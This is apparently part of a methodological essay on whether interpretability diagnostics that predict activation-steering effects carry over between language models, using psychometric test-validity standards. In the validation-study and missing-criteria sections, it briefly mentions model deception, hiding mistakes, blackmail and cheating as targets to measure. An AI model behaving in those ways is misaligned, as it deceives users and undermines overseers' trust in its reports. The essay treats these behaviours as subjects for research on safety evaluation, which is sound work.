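Differential prediction is easier to test because it requires only the scores and the outcomes. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966; journal version 1968) defines a test as biased for a group if its predictions for that group are consistently too high or too low. The study compared Black and White students at three colleges. At two, the lines relating SAT scores to grades did not differ significantly. At the third they did, and Black students earned lower grades than the test predicted.

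Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, give the regression that researchers have used since. With a steering effect as the outcome, it becomes

ΔP = b₀ + b₁A + b₂M + b₃AM + e

where A is the diagnostic score and M is 0 for concepts tested in the small model and 1 for those tested in the large one.

- b₀ is the expected steering effect in the small model when the diagnostic is zero.
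- b₁ is how much the effect rises in the small model for each unit of the diagnostic.
- b₂ is how much higher or lower the large model's line starts. If b₃ is zero, this is the error from using the small model's line at every score.
- b₃ is the difference between the two slopes. If it is negative, a high score promises less steering in the large model.

The models' expected effects differ by b₂ + b₃A at a score of A. The small model's predictions carry over to the larger one only if both coefficients are close to zero. With models of many sizes, M can be the number of times the smallest model's size has doubled, assuming each doubling has the same effect.

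Differences in slope are hard to detect. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, cite reviews in which typical validation studies of job tests had about 70 to 110 participants, which they consider far too few. They estimate that even a comparison of 17,020 White workers with 1,212 African American workers had only a 10% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in its data. Noisy ratings and a narrow range of scores reduced the comparison's power.

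Steering studies are much smaller. On Gemma-2-2B, the slope over Billa's 24 concepts is 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.05. If a researcher measured the slope in a second model equally precisely, with independent errors, the two slopes would have to differ by about 0.2, or two thirds of the Gemma slope, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With samples this small, a non-significant b₃ is weak evidence that a diagnostic carries over to another model.

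### Perfect rankings with the wrong threshold

In this invented example, each concept steers equally well in both models, but its diagnostic score is 0.10 higher in the large one.

| Concept | Score, small model | Score, large model | Steering effect in both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Sizes | 0.06 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Colours | 0.08 | 0.18 | 4 |
| Plurals | 0.12 | 0.22 | 6 |
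| Months | 0.20 | 0.30 | 10 |
| Capitals | 0.30 | 0.40 | 15 |

A team needs an effect of at least 5 points. It decides to steer any concept that scores above 0.10, because that threshold classifies all six concepts correctly in the small model. Although the rank correlation between score and effect is 1 in both models, every concept passes the threshold in the large model, so the team would waste effort on steering shapes, sizes and colours.

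The regression detects the problem: b₁ is 50 and b₃ is zero, but b₂ is −5, so the small model's line overpredicts by 5 points for every concept in the large model. If the large model had instead doubled each score, b₂ would be zero and b₃ would be −25, and two concepts would wrongly pass. Correlations can't detect either error, because adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number leaves a correlation unchanged.

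Pooling the groups can also hide the problem. *Consequences of Disregarding Metric Invariance on Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Psychological Tests* (Blanco-Canitrot, Alvarado and Ondé, 2018) describes a simulation in which two groups took a ten-question test with a single cut-off. When five of the questions were turned into pure noise for one group, the share of successful people whom the test identified fell only from 0.75 to 0.71 overall, but it fell to 0.63 in that group and rose to 0.79 in the other. A diagnostic validated on concepts pooled from several models could likewise fail in one of them without much effect on the pooled result.

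### Evidence up to about eight billion parameters

The most detailed evidence on size comes from Billa's five Pythia models. We calculated the last column of the table by dividing the mean steering effect by the mean A_lin. This ratio is a rough substitute for the slope, since Billa published results for individual concepts only for Gemma.

| Parameters | Spearman | Mean A_lin | Mean ΔP | ΔP per unit of A_lin |
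|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.42 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.20 |
| 410 million | 0.71 | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.51 |
| 1 billion | 0.68 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.25 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.86 | 0.111 | 0.030 | 0.27 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.86 | 0.118 | 0.037 | 0.31 |

The rise in correlation from 0.42 to 0.86 is probably too large to be due to chance, although a wider spread of scores may explain part of it. But the correlation is the same at 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, so the data give no reason to expect further improvement in larger models.

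The last column matters more for a threshold. Its figures range from 0.20 to 0.51 and don't rise steadily with model size. They would be roughly equal if one line fitted every model and passed close to zero. One or two concepts that steer unusually well could account for the 0.51, so this is only weak evidence that the slopes differ.

A single concept on a larger model suggests a much bigger difference. For continents, Billa reports a peak A_lin of 0.70 and a steering effect of 77 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. The line fitted to Gemma-2-2B predicts an effect of about 20 points at that score. Continents also have the largest steering effect of all the pairs on Gemma, so the ranking may well be right while the predicted effect is too small by a factor of almost four.

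The correlation among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1 also varies between models. It is 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.86 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The smallest of these five models has the highest correlation, although Billa describes the relationship as moderate on smaller models and strong on larger ones. Model family may matter more than size. Chance could also contribute to the differences, since each correlation covers only 9 to 14 concepts. The 95% interval is −0.25 to 0.87 for Pythia and 0.73 to 0.98 for the smaller Qwen model.

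Billa's case for screening concepts on a small model rests on correlations between models. A_lin measured on Qwen2.5-1.5B correlates with steering effects at 0.85 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.88 on Qwen2.5-7B. Each larger model's own A_lin is only slightly more predictive, at 0.91 and 0.90. But in the practical guidelines, Billa reports cross-model correlations from 0.64 to 0.88, so the correlation was considerably weaker for at least one pair of models.

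If another model's activations predict steering almost as well as the model's own, the diagnostic may mostly measure something about the concepts, such as how common the words are or how obvious the prompts make the answer. That is fine for screening, but it is another reason to compare A_lin with predictors that use no activations, like word frequency or the model's accuracy on the prompts.

### Why five models are not five replications

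Billa tested five models on essentially the same word pairs in the same templates, so the five correlations, which range from 0.86 to 0.91, share any error that comes from the choice of pairs. They are therefore weaker evidence than five independent replications would be.

A standard formula shows how little the extra models may add. If k estimates have sampling errors that correlate with one another at c, their average is as precise as the average of

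k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent estimates. With five models and a c of 0.8, this is about 1.2. Even a thousand models would be worth only 1.25 independent studies. The value of 0.8 is invented, but c is presumably well above zero because the models share their concepts and learned from similar text.

Testing five models makes it unlikely that the result is specific to Gemma. To learn about other concepts too, a researcher could test each model on new word pairs, plus a few shared pairs for comparing the models' lines.

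Earlier work also suggests that steering depends heavily on the choice of concept. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Steerability, or how well steering worked on each dataset, had a correlation of 0.77 between the two models. When the team added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.59. They concluded that steerability is "mostly a property of the dataset", though the lower figure leaves considerable room for differences between models. They tested only these two models and listed the lack of larger ones as a limitation.

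### Single studies of larger models

Later studies have steered models of up to 72 billion parameters, but three of them measured only the steering effect and didn't test whether a diagnostic predicts which concepts will steer. These three are still relevant because the regression assumes that the steering effect means the same thing in both models, and they disagree about what happens to that effect as models grow.

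*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that steering had less effect in larger models. Its fitted exponential curve gives peak effects of about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. The curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three models, so a good fit is no evidence that the curve is right. The study also covers only refusal.

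*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports a similar decline from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to a 32-billion-parameter one. Its measure combines steering success with the coherence and diversity of the text. The smaller model did significantly better in eight of the 16 combinations of dataset and steering method, and the larger model did significantly better in two.

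Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, argue that the units used for steering strength can make steering appear to improve with model size. Researchers often add a steering vector at its natural length or multiply it by a fixed number. Across five Qwen3 models, the natural length ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the activations, with no clear relation to model size. The same multiplier therefore produced a much larger relative change in the activations of some models than others. Steering appeared to improve steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters when measured with these units, at a fixed layer, and by the probability of the first target token.

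The team then set the strength to a fraction of the activations' length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

Here ‖h‖ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, d̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and c is the chosen fraction. They also compared the target word with a control word, and chose the layer and strength on some of their 24 concepts before testing on the others. The effect then rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73), so the apparent improvement was no longer significant. The five models averaged about 12 on the same scale.

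That interval comes from resampling the concepts, which treats the five models as fixed. If we instead treat the models as the sample, the published averages give an interval of roughly −3.7 to 4.3. The average effect could therefore grow or shrink by a third with each doubling. The effect also differs greatly between model families at similar sizes. It was 29.4 in Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 6.9 in Qwen3 (4 billion).

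Steering still worked in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters that Wu, Zhao and Chen tested. The effects were 4.5 to 7.1 in four of them and 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B. The team tried fewer layers and strengths on these models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those for smaller models. They also caution that equal fractions of the activations' length may not be equal doses. If they aren't, a regression on model size could give non-zero b₂ and b₃ because the doses differ, even if the diagnostic worked equally well in every model.

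### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested a diagnostic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable models at the time. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then computed a steering vector for each emotion by averaging the activations for that emotion and subtracting the average over all the emotions.

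The team also had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score, a rating used in chess, for each activity. The diagnostic for an emotion was the correlation between the activities' Elo scores and how strongly their descriptions activated the emotion vector. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

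The criterion was the change in the Elo scores of half the activities when an emotion vector steered the model as it read them. Steering with "blissful" raised those scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the diagnostic correlated with the steering effect at 0.85.

The standard formula gives the correlation of 0.85 a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.92, which is narrower than Billa's because there are more concepts. But the team chose the 35 emotions to cover the range of positive and negative correlations. If the diagnostic scores of those 35 were 1.5 times as spread out as the scores of all 171, Thorndike's formula would lower the correlation to 0.73. The figure of 1.5 is hypothetical, but the team calculated the diagnostic for every emotion and could easily check the actual spread.

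This is good evidence that a diagnostic can predict steering effects in a very capable model. It isn't evidence that A_lin does, or that a threshold carries over from a smaller model, because the study used a different diagnostic and only one model. The 0.85 also measures only how well the diagnostic predicts effects on the model's stated preferences, although Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors affect blackmail and cheating on tasks too.

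Some of their other evidence may reveal less about the model than it seems to. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story-writing procedure but replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging these over a story was enough to identify its emotion, even on new topics and when the writer could not name the emotion. That test did not cover the steering results, but word vectors would still make a useful rival diagnostic. If the association between "hostile" and the words describing an activity predicted the steering effect as well as the activations did, reading the activations would be unnecessary.

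### Untested on current models

None of these studies tested a threshold from a small model on a current frontier system such as Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. The studies of large open models didn't include a diagnostic, and the emotion study had no smaller model for comparison. Outside researchers can't run this test on their own, because A_lin requires a model's activations and output matrix, which developers of closed models don't usually release.

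To run the comparison, a developer could steer the same 50 concepts in a small and a large model, set the strengths relative to the activations, and fit the regression. If b₂ or b₃ were large, the developer would need a new threshold for the large model, even if the concepts kept the same order. Fifty concepts would be too few to rule out moderate differences in slope, so the developer should also report how many concepts the old threshold misclassified.

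## What standards of predictive validity would require

Schools and employers routinely test people who were not in the validation study, and there are written rules about what testers must show before they do. The main American rulebook is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by AERA, APA and NCME, the professional bodies for education research, psychology and educational measurement. The 2014 edition is still current. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced a committee to revise it, and AERA and NCME were still inviting comments on the proposed changes at their 2026 meetings.

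Personnel psychologists also have the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, which the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology updated in 2018 to agree with the 2014 Standards. US agencies judge hiring tests by the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, presumably these.

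Most of the requirements in these documents apply with little change to validating a steering diagnostic, though none are binding there. The documents draw on decades of work on the same inference, from the cases in a study to cases outside it.

### What a tester has to show

*Validity*, the opening chapter of the 2014 Standards, calls it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without saying what the test is for. A mathematics test may be good for placing students in courses but bad for evaluating their teachers. Similarly, nobody can check the claim that A_lin is valid unless it states a specific use, such as using a peak A_lin above 0.1 to pick out word pairs that steer well in Gemma-2-2B.

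The table gives the most relevant standards by number, with an equivalent for steering.

| Standard | What the tester must do | Equivalent for a steering diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | State the intended use and population | Name the decision, the eligible concepts and the models |
| 1.8 | Describe the sample and whatever limits how representative it is | List the concepts, how the team chose them and which ones it dropped |
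| 1.17 | Report the quality of the criterion | Report how repeatable the steering measurement is and whether it captures the outcome that matters |
| 1.18 | Give the outcomes to expect at given scores | Publish the regression line and the scatter around it |
| 1.19 | Cross-validate any fitted combination of predictors | Predict concepts that played no part in the design |
| 1.20 | Report uncertainty when generalising beyond the sample | Calculate intervals over concepts, not over prompts |
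| 1.21 | Report corrected and uncorrected correlations | Do the same for any correction for noise or spread |
| 1.4 | Justify any use that nobody has validated | Supply new evidence before applying the diagnostic to deception |

The criterion also has to be "operationally distinct from the test". A_lin comes close to breaking this rule because it and Billa's criterion concern the same target word and use the same output matrix, so part of their correlation may come from the shared method. Having a judge grade whole passages would better separate the criterion from the test, if the judge is reliable.

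The reliability of AI evaluations is often unknown. Caban (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Caban also cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. Caban proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy a system. Alpha measures agreement, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

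Standard 1.19 covers tests that combine several predictors, because weights fitted to one sample partly fit its chance variation. Picking the best of 26 layers, or the best of several readouts, has the same effect even when the final diagnostic is a single number. The Uniform Guidelines warn employers about the similar practice of trying many tests and then relying on the few that happened to work.

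Testers also distinguish predictive studies, which collect the outcome some time after the score, from concurrent ones, which collect both at about the same time. The delay matters for students because they change. A model with fixed weights doesn't change, so researchers could take both measurements on the same day if they commit to their predictions before seeing any outcomes.

Developers and users share this responsibility. Under Standard 1.3, a developer who expects people to use a test in an unsupported way should warn them. Under Standard 1.4, anyone who uses a test in an unsupported way has to justify that use. A safety team that applied A_lin to deception would therefore need to provide its own evidence, and couldn't rely on Billa's correlation over word pairs.

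### Carrying validity to a new setting

Personnel psychologists disagreed for years about whether an employer needs its own validation study. The same test could correlate well with performance in one company and hardly at all in another, even for jobs that looked identical. Psychologists usually concluded that validity is specific to the situation, so every employer had to validate the test locally.

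In 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation was sampling error. Suppose a test's true correlation with performance is 0.30 in every company, and each company studies 70 workers. By chance alone, 95% of the studies will find correlations between about 0.07 and 0.50, and more than a quarter will find no significant relationship. Someone comparing these studies might try to explain the variation by differences between the companies, even though the test predicts performance equally well in all of them. Differences in the reliability of performance ratings and in the range of scores also make correlations vary in ways that don't reflect how well the test predicts performance.

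Their remedy was to calculate how much variation these artifacts would produce and subtract it:

real variance = observed variance − variance expected from artifacts

If the correlations from past studies vary little after correction, an employer can use their average instead of running a new study. The Standards accept this when there are many past studies, they represent the new situation well, and their corrected results are consistent. A small local study may then be more misleading than the average. Local evidence is worth relatively more when past studies are few or inconsistent, or when the new situation is markedly different.

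A weakness of the argument is that failing to find real variation among a few small studies doesn't show there is none. The corrections also depend on assumptions about range and reliability, and Sackett and colleagues' large cut to the estimated validity of ability tests shows how much these assumptions can matter.

We can try the subtraction on a steering diagnostic using Billa's five main models, which have correlations of 0.86, 0.86, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.91. On Fisher's scale, these have a standard deviation of 0.11, but sampling error alone should produce one of about 0.22 across independent samples of 24 concepts. No variation remains after subtracting sampling error, so on Schmidt and Hunter's approach we might expect the diagnostic to do equally well in a sixth model. But the five studies share their word pairs, so the effect of an unlucky choice of pairs would not show up in the variation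 between them. At most, the result supports using the same pairs in another model of a similar kind.

Billa's earlier comparison, which found a correlation of 0.18 over about 14 mixed families, is a better test of the disagreement. Someone who thinks validity is specific to the situation would say that families with different formats and numbers of answers are different situations, and that the diagnostic works in only one of them. Schmidt and Hunter's side would attribute the low correlation to noise from the families with three or four prompts. Noise is a possible explanation, because the 95% interval around 0.18 reaches 0.65, and a correlation of 0.86 would fall to 0.65 if the steering measure had 57% of the reliability it had in the later study. Rerunning the mixed families with 80 prompts each would show which side is right.

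Neither side could conclude much about deception. Schmidt and Hunter's method needs past studies that represent the new situation, and none of the steering studies do. Their warning about small local studies still applies. If a team tested a diagnostic on eight safety concepts and found a correlation of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.51 to 0.83. An interval that wide would not justify trusting the diagnostic, or abandoning it if it had worked well elsewhere.

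Testers can also borrow evidence in other ways. The Uniform Guidelines let an employer rely on someone else's study if the workers in both jobs do substantially the same work. The SIOP Principles also allow psychologists to break a job into components and combine evidence of a test's validity for each one. For steering, the components might be whether a concept has a single-word answer, whether it shows up in one sentence or only over several paragraphs, and whether recognising it requires knowing what the model believes. There is currently plenty of evidence for concepts with a single-word answer, but almost none for concepts that depend on the model's beliefs.

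### When a mechanism can replace a broad sample

Researchers often extrapolate from very few cases because they know how something works. Penicillin kills bacteria by stopping them from building cell walls, so doctors can expect it to fail against *Mycoplasma*, which has no cell wall, without testing a random sample of strains. Predicting success this way is harder because some bacteria with cell walls also make an enzyme that destroys penicillin.

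Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability claims need this kind of causal support to generalise. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three questions, in which evidence from a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. For refusal, the question on the lowest rung is whether some activations go together with refusing. On the middle rung, it is whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. On the top rung, it is whether, on a particular prompt where the model complied, a different activation would have made it refuse.

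A steering experiment belongs on the middle rung. It shows that adding a vector changes the output under the tested conditions, but not that the vector is the model's own representation of the concept. As Joshi and colleagues point out, if the honest examples in a training set are also the more formal ones, nobody can tell a direction for honesty from one for formality. The vector could then steer well on similar prompts but fail where honest text is informal or formal text is dishonest.

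Published papers often blur these levels. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of 53.5% could imply more than the method supports, for example when a probe detects a concept and the result is described as showing that the model "encodes" it. The rate was nearly the same inside and outside the abstracts. Language models labelled the claims, and their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, below Caban's minimum even for exploratory work. The audit counted hedged claims at full strength, and treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers the figure to 47%. The 95% interval, about 44% to 63%, comes from resampling hand-picked papers, so it has the same limitation as an interval over hand-picked concepts. Joshi and colleagues say that the audit measures how readers might misread the papers and isn't evidence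 that the findings are wrong.

Billa's work spans two of the rungs. Each steering effect comes from an intervention, but the correlation between A_lin and those effects is an association across concepts. The proposed mechanism, that A_lin is high when the steering vector points towards the output word, is a causal explanation of the association. A researcher could test it by removing that part of the vector. If u is the output direction for the target word and w is the steering vector, the altered vector is

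w′ = w − ((u · w) / (u · u)) u

Because u · w′ is zero, the altered vector can't push directly towards the word. If steering still works, the effect must come from what the later layers do with the rest of the vector. A_lin might predict that effect too, but not because of the proposed mechanism.

If the effect does disappear, it would be reasonable to extrapolate to new word pairs, as long as the mechanism operates for them too. Checking that a mechanism works the same way in a new case can require so much study of that case that there is nothing left to extrapolate, a problem the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. For word pairs, a researcher can avoid this problem by building the steering vector and seeing how highly it ranks the target word, which takes no steering. For even/odd, this check would have revealed the failure in advance.

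The check doesn't help with deception because deception has no target word, just as a drug that attacks cell walls doesn't help against bacteria without them. The better we understand why A_lin works on word pairs, the less reason we have to expect it to work on a concept that shows up only over several paragraphs. A different diagnostic might work there, but it would need a different mechanism.

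Mechanisms are also harder to identify in networks than in drugs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes overdetermination, in which several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour. Removing one may change nothing because another compensates, and finding one doesn't rule out others. A pathway that carries steering effects for word pairs in one model could therefore matter much less in another.

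A mechanism can show where a diagnostic should fail, and it can justify extending the diagnostic to concepts where someone can check that the mechanism operates. Estimating the typical size of the errors still requires a sample of concepts.

### Plausible results from random networks

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

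*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with an untrained BERT language model, whose weights were random. Across 300 film-review sentences, some of its activations still correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. It doesn't remove the probe's result, because a random network's activations still carry information about the input words, and words like "terrible" predict a bad review. Other researchers have obtained interpretable-looking SAE features, and even causal explanations, from random networks.

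A probe's accuracy should be compared with its accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, rather than with chance. The same baseline applies to steering diagnostics. If scores from an untrained network predict how well concepts steer in the trained one, the diagnostic is measuring something about the prompts, such as how distinctive their vocabulary is. That might still be useful, but it would be easier to measure the vocabulary directly.

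### A validation study for a steering diagnostic

Suppose a team wants to use a diagnostic to decide which concepts, including some related to safety, are worth steering in a particular model. The team could proceed as follows.

1. **State the use.** The team specifies the model, the steering method and what counts as success, such as a rise of at least 20 percentage points in the share of passages that express the concept and still answer the prompt.
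2. **Write the list.** It publishes every eligible concept before testing any. Safety behaviours could come from the developer's usage policy, incident reports and existing sets of test questions. Near-duplicates, such as a teacher persona and a tutor persona, become one entry, so that a held-out concept never has a twin in the development set.
3. **Draw at random.** The team divides the list into strata, meaning kinds of concept, and lets a random number generator choose within each one.
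4. **Develop.** It uses one set of concepts to settle the layer, the prompts and the prediction formula.
5. **Register.** It computes the diagnostic for every held-out concept and publishes a predicted effect and an interval for each, before steering any of them.
6. **Steer and grade.** It uses new prompts, and graders who don't know the predictions. It steers some concepts twice with different prompts to estimate the reliability of the outcome.

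The table gives one possible allocation of 400 concepts.

| Stratum | Example | Development | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | hot / cold | 40 | 40 |
| Formats and styles | sarcasm | 40 | 40 |
| Topics and personas | writing like a lawyer | 40 | 40 |
| Safety-relevant behaviours | hiding a mistake from the user | 40 | 120 |

The safety stratum is the largest because the team needs a separate answer for it. Half of the 240 held-out concepts come from this stratum, probably far more than its share of the list, so an unweighted average over all of them would not describe any population of interest. The team should report results for each stratum separately.

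The figure of 120 comes from a sample-size calculation. A diagnostic with a Pearson correlation of 0.60 reduces the typical prediction error by 20%, since √(1 − 0.60²) is 0.80. Suppose the team considers anything less not worth having. It wants enough concepts for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval will lie above 0.60. If z₁ is Fisher's z for the true correlation and z₀ is Fisher's z for 0.60, the number needed is

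n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / (z₁ − z₀))² + 3

| True correlation | Concepts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1,166 |
| 0.70 | 262 |
| 0.75 | 104 |
| 0.80 | 51 |
| 0.86 | 25 |

If the team expects a correlation of 0.75, it needs 104 safety concepts, or 120 to allow for some that turn out to be unusable. The last row shows that Billa's 24 concepts would have been almost enough if they had been drawn at random and the Pearson correlation had been 0.86. The Pearson correlation was actually 0.78, which would require 67 concepts. Among the concepts above the cut-off it was 0.58, and if that were the true value, no sample would be large enough. The formula also assumes a bell-shaped cloud of points, so a team that expects a cluster at the floor should simulate its own design.

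A cut-off for ruling concepts out needs a different calculation, because it has to bound how often a concept below the cut-off steers well anyway. Billa found no such exceptions among eight concepts with an A_lin below 0.05, but at 95% confidence the true exception rate could still be as high as 31%. With n concepts and no exceptions, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so lowering it to 5% takes 59 concepts. The safety stratum would provide about that many if half of its held-out concepts scored low.

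The team can use conformal prediction to calculate prediction intervals without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. Within each stratum, the team fits the line to 21 of the 40 development concepts, predicts the other 19, and sorts the 19 errors by absolute size. The 18th smallest error sets how far the interval extends on either side of a new prediction. If the new concept comes from the same list, the interval will contain the true effect 90% of the time, averaged over repeated studies. With only 19 errors, coverage in any one study could easily be 80% or 97%, and the team can use the held-out concepts to estimate it. The intervals also have the same width at every score, although the errors on Billa's data were much larger at high scores. The team should therefore report separately how often the intervals contained the true effect for high-scoring concepts.

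The diagnostic has to beat simple predictors on the held-out concepts, such as the average effect in the stratum, the frequency of the relevant words, the model's accuracy on the prompts, the length of the steering vector, and static word vectors. Standard 1.19 suggests measuring how much accuracy a test adds to the information already available. If A_lin lowers the typical error from 6 points to 4 but accuracy on the prompts does the same, A_lin adds nothing unless using both lowers the error further.

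For the random-network control, the team randomizes the model's weights, computes the diagnostic on the same prompts, and tests how well the result predicts the trained model's steering effects. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests controls that take less compute and need no new network, such as shuffling the labels or applying a random rotation to the activations.

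These controls have to suit the diagnostic. A_lin will presumably be close to zero in a random network, because the right word would almost never rank first among 256,000 tokens, so beating that control shows little. Randomly rotating the activations leaves all the distances between them unchanged, so the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai tested stays exactly the same. The ratio would therefore appear to fail that control even if it were a perfect diagnostic.

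### The objection from cost

Other teams have run larger studies than one with 400 concepts. At Wu and colleagues' rate of 140 passages per concept for one method and layer, 400 concepts would need 56,000 passages, compared with their 70,000. Fan and colleagues generated about 1.4 million texts. So the computing required isn't a good reason to stop at two dozen concepts when testing small open models. Writing and checking good prompts for 160 safety behaviours is probably the harder part.

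There may not be 160 distinct safety behaviours. If a team can think of only 70, it can test them all. The concepts are then a fixed facet, so choosing them adds no sampling error, but the results don't cover behaviours that nobody thought to include.

Steering a large model takes a lot of compute. To reduce it, the team can steer the held-out concepts in random order, in batches, and stop early under a rule it registered in advance. Teams can also share steering results, because the results don't depend on the diagnostic. Once one team publishes the measured effects for 400 concepts, anyone with the same model can test a new diagnostic with little more compute than it takes to process the prompts. But after many people have tuned their diagnostics on the same 400, those concepts no longer work as a held-out test, so someone should keep a portion of the results private.

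The 2014 Standards allow for both sides of this objection. Higher stakes may call for stronger evidence, and testers may have to rely on fewer data when data are more expensive to collect. A researcher who only wants to know which concepts to try next doesn't need this study, since a wrong guess wastes one steering run. A developer who plans to tell a regulator that the company can suppress deception in a deployed model has much less excuse for skipping it.

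### The objection from missing criteria

A larger sample doesn't help if nobody can measure the outcome. Researchers have no confirmed cases of a model strategically deceiving its developers, so they can't check whether a diagnostic predicts such deception. Proxy measurements have problems too. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied on pass or fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. They also warn that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does.

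Steering is somewhat easier to validate than lie detection because its criterion is a change in behaviour. A team can ask a model factual questions that it answers correctly under a neutral prompt, steer it, and count how many answers become false. The team doesn't have to determine what the model believed each time if it claims only that the diagnostic predicts changes in the rate of false answers. Calling the result "deception" would require a way to establish what the model believed, which is the criterion that lie detection lacks.

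The team can also use several imperfect criteria, such as false answers, false reports about completed tasks, and concealed mistakes in staged agent work. A diagnostic that predicts all of these is more believable than one that predicts only the first. If it predicts only some, which ones it predicts may show what it actually measures.

Validating a test doesn't always require a criterion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (1978), part of the Uniform Guidelines, also allows an employer to rely on content validity, meaning that the test samples the work itself, or on construct validity, meaning that the test measures a trait that matters for the job. Construct evidence for a deception diagnostic might show that its score rises when a model has a reason to mislead someone and stays the same when only the topic or tone changes. That would support calling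 the diagnostic a measure of deception, but it wouldn't show how much a steering vector reduces deception or how often the diagnostic is wrong. A developer would need both figures to rely on it.

If no acceptable criterion exists for a use, the statement of intended use has to leave that use out. Yu and colleagues found that only 34% of the benchmarks specified which risks they did not cover. A diagnostic's documentation could state in one sentence that nobody has tested it on strategic deception and that a high score is no evidence that steering will prevent such deception.
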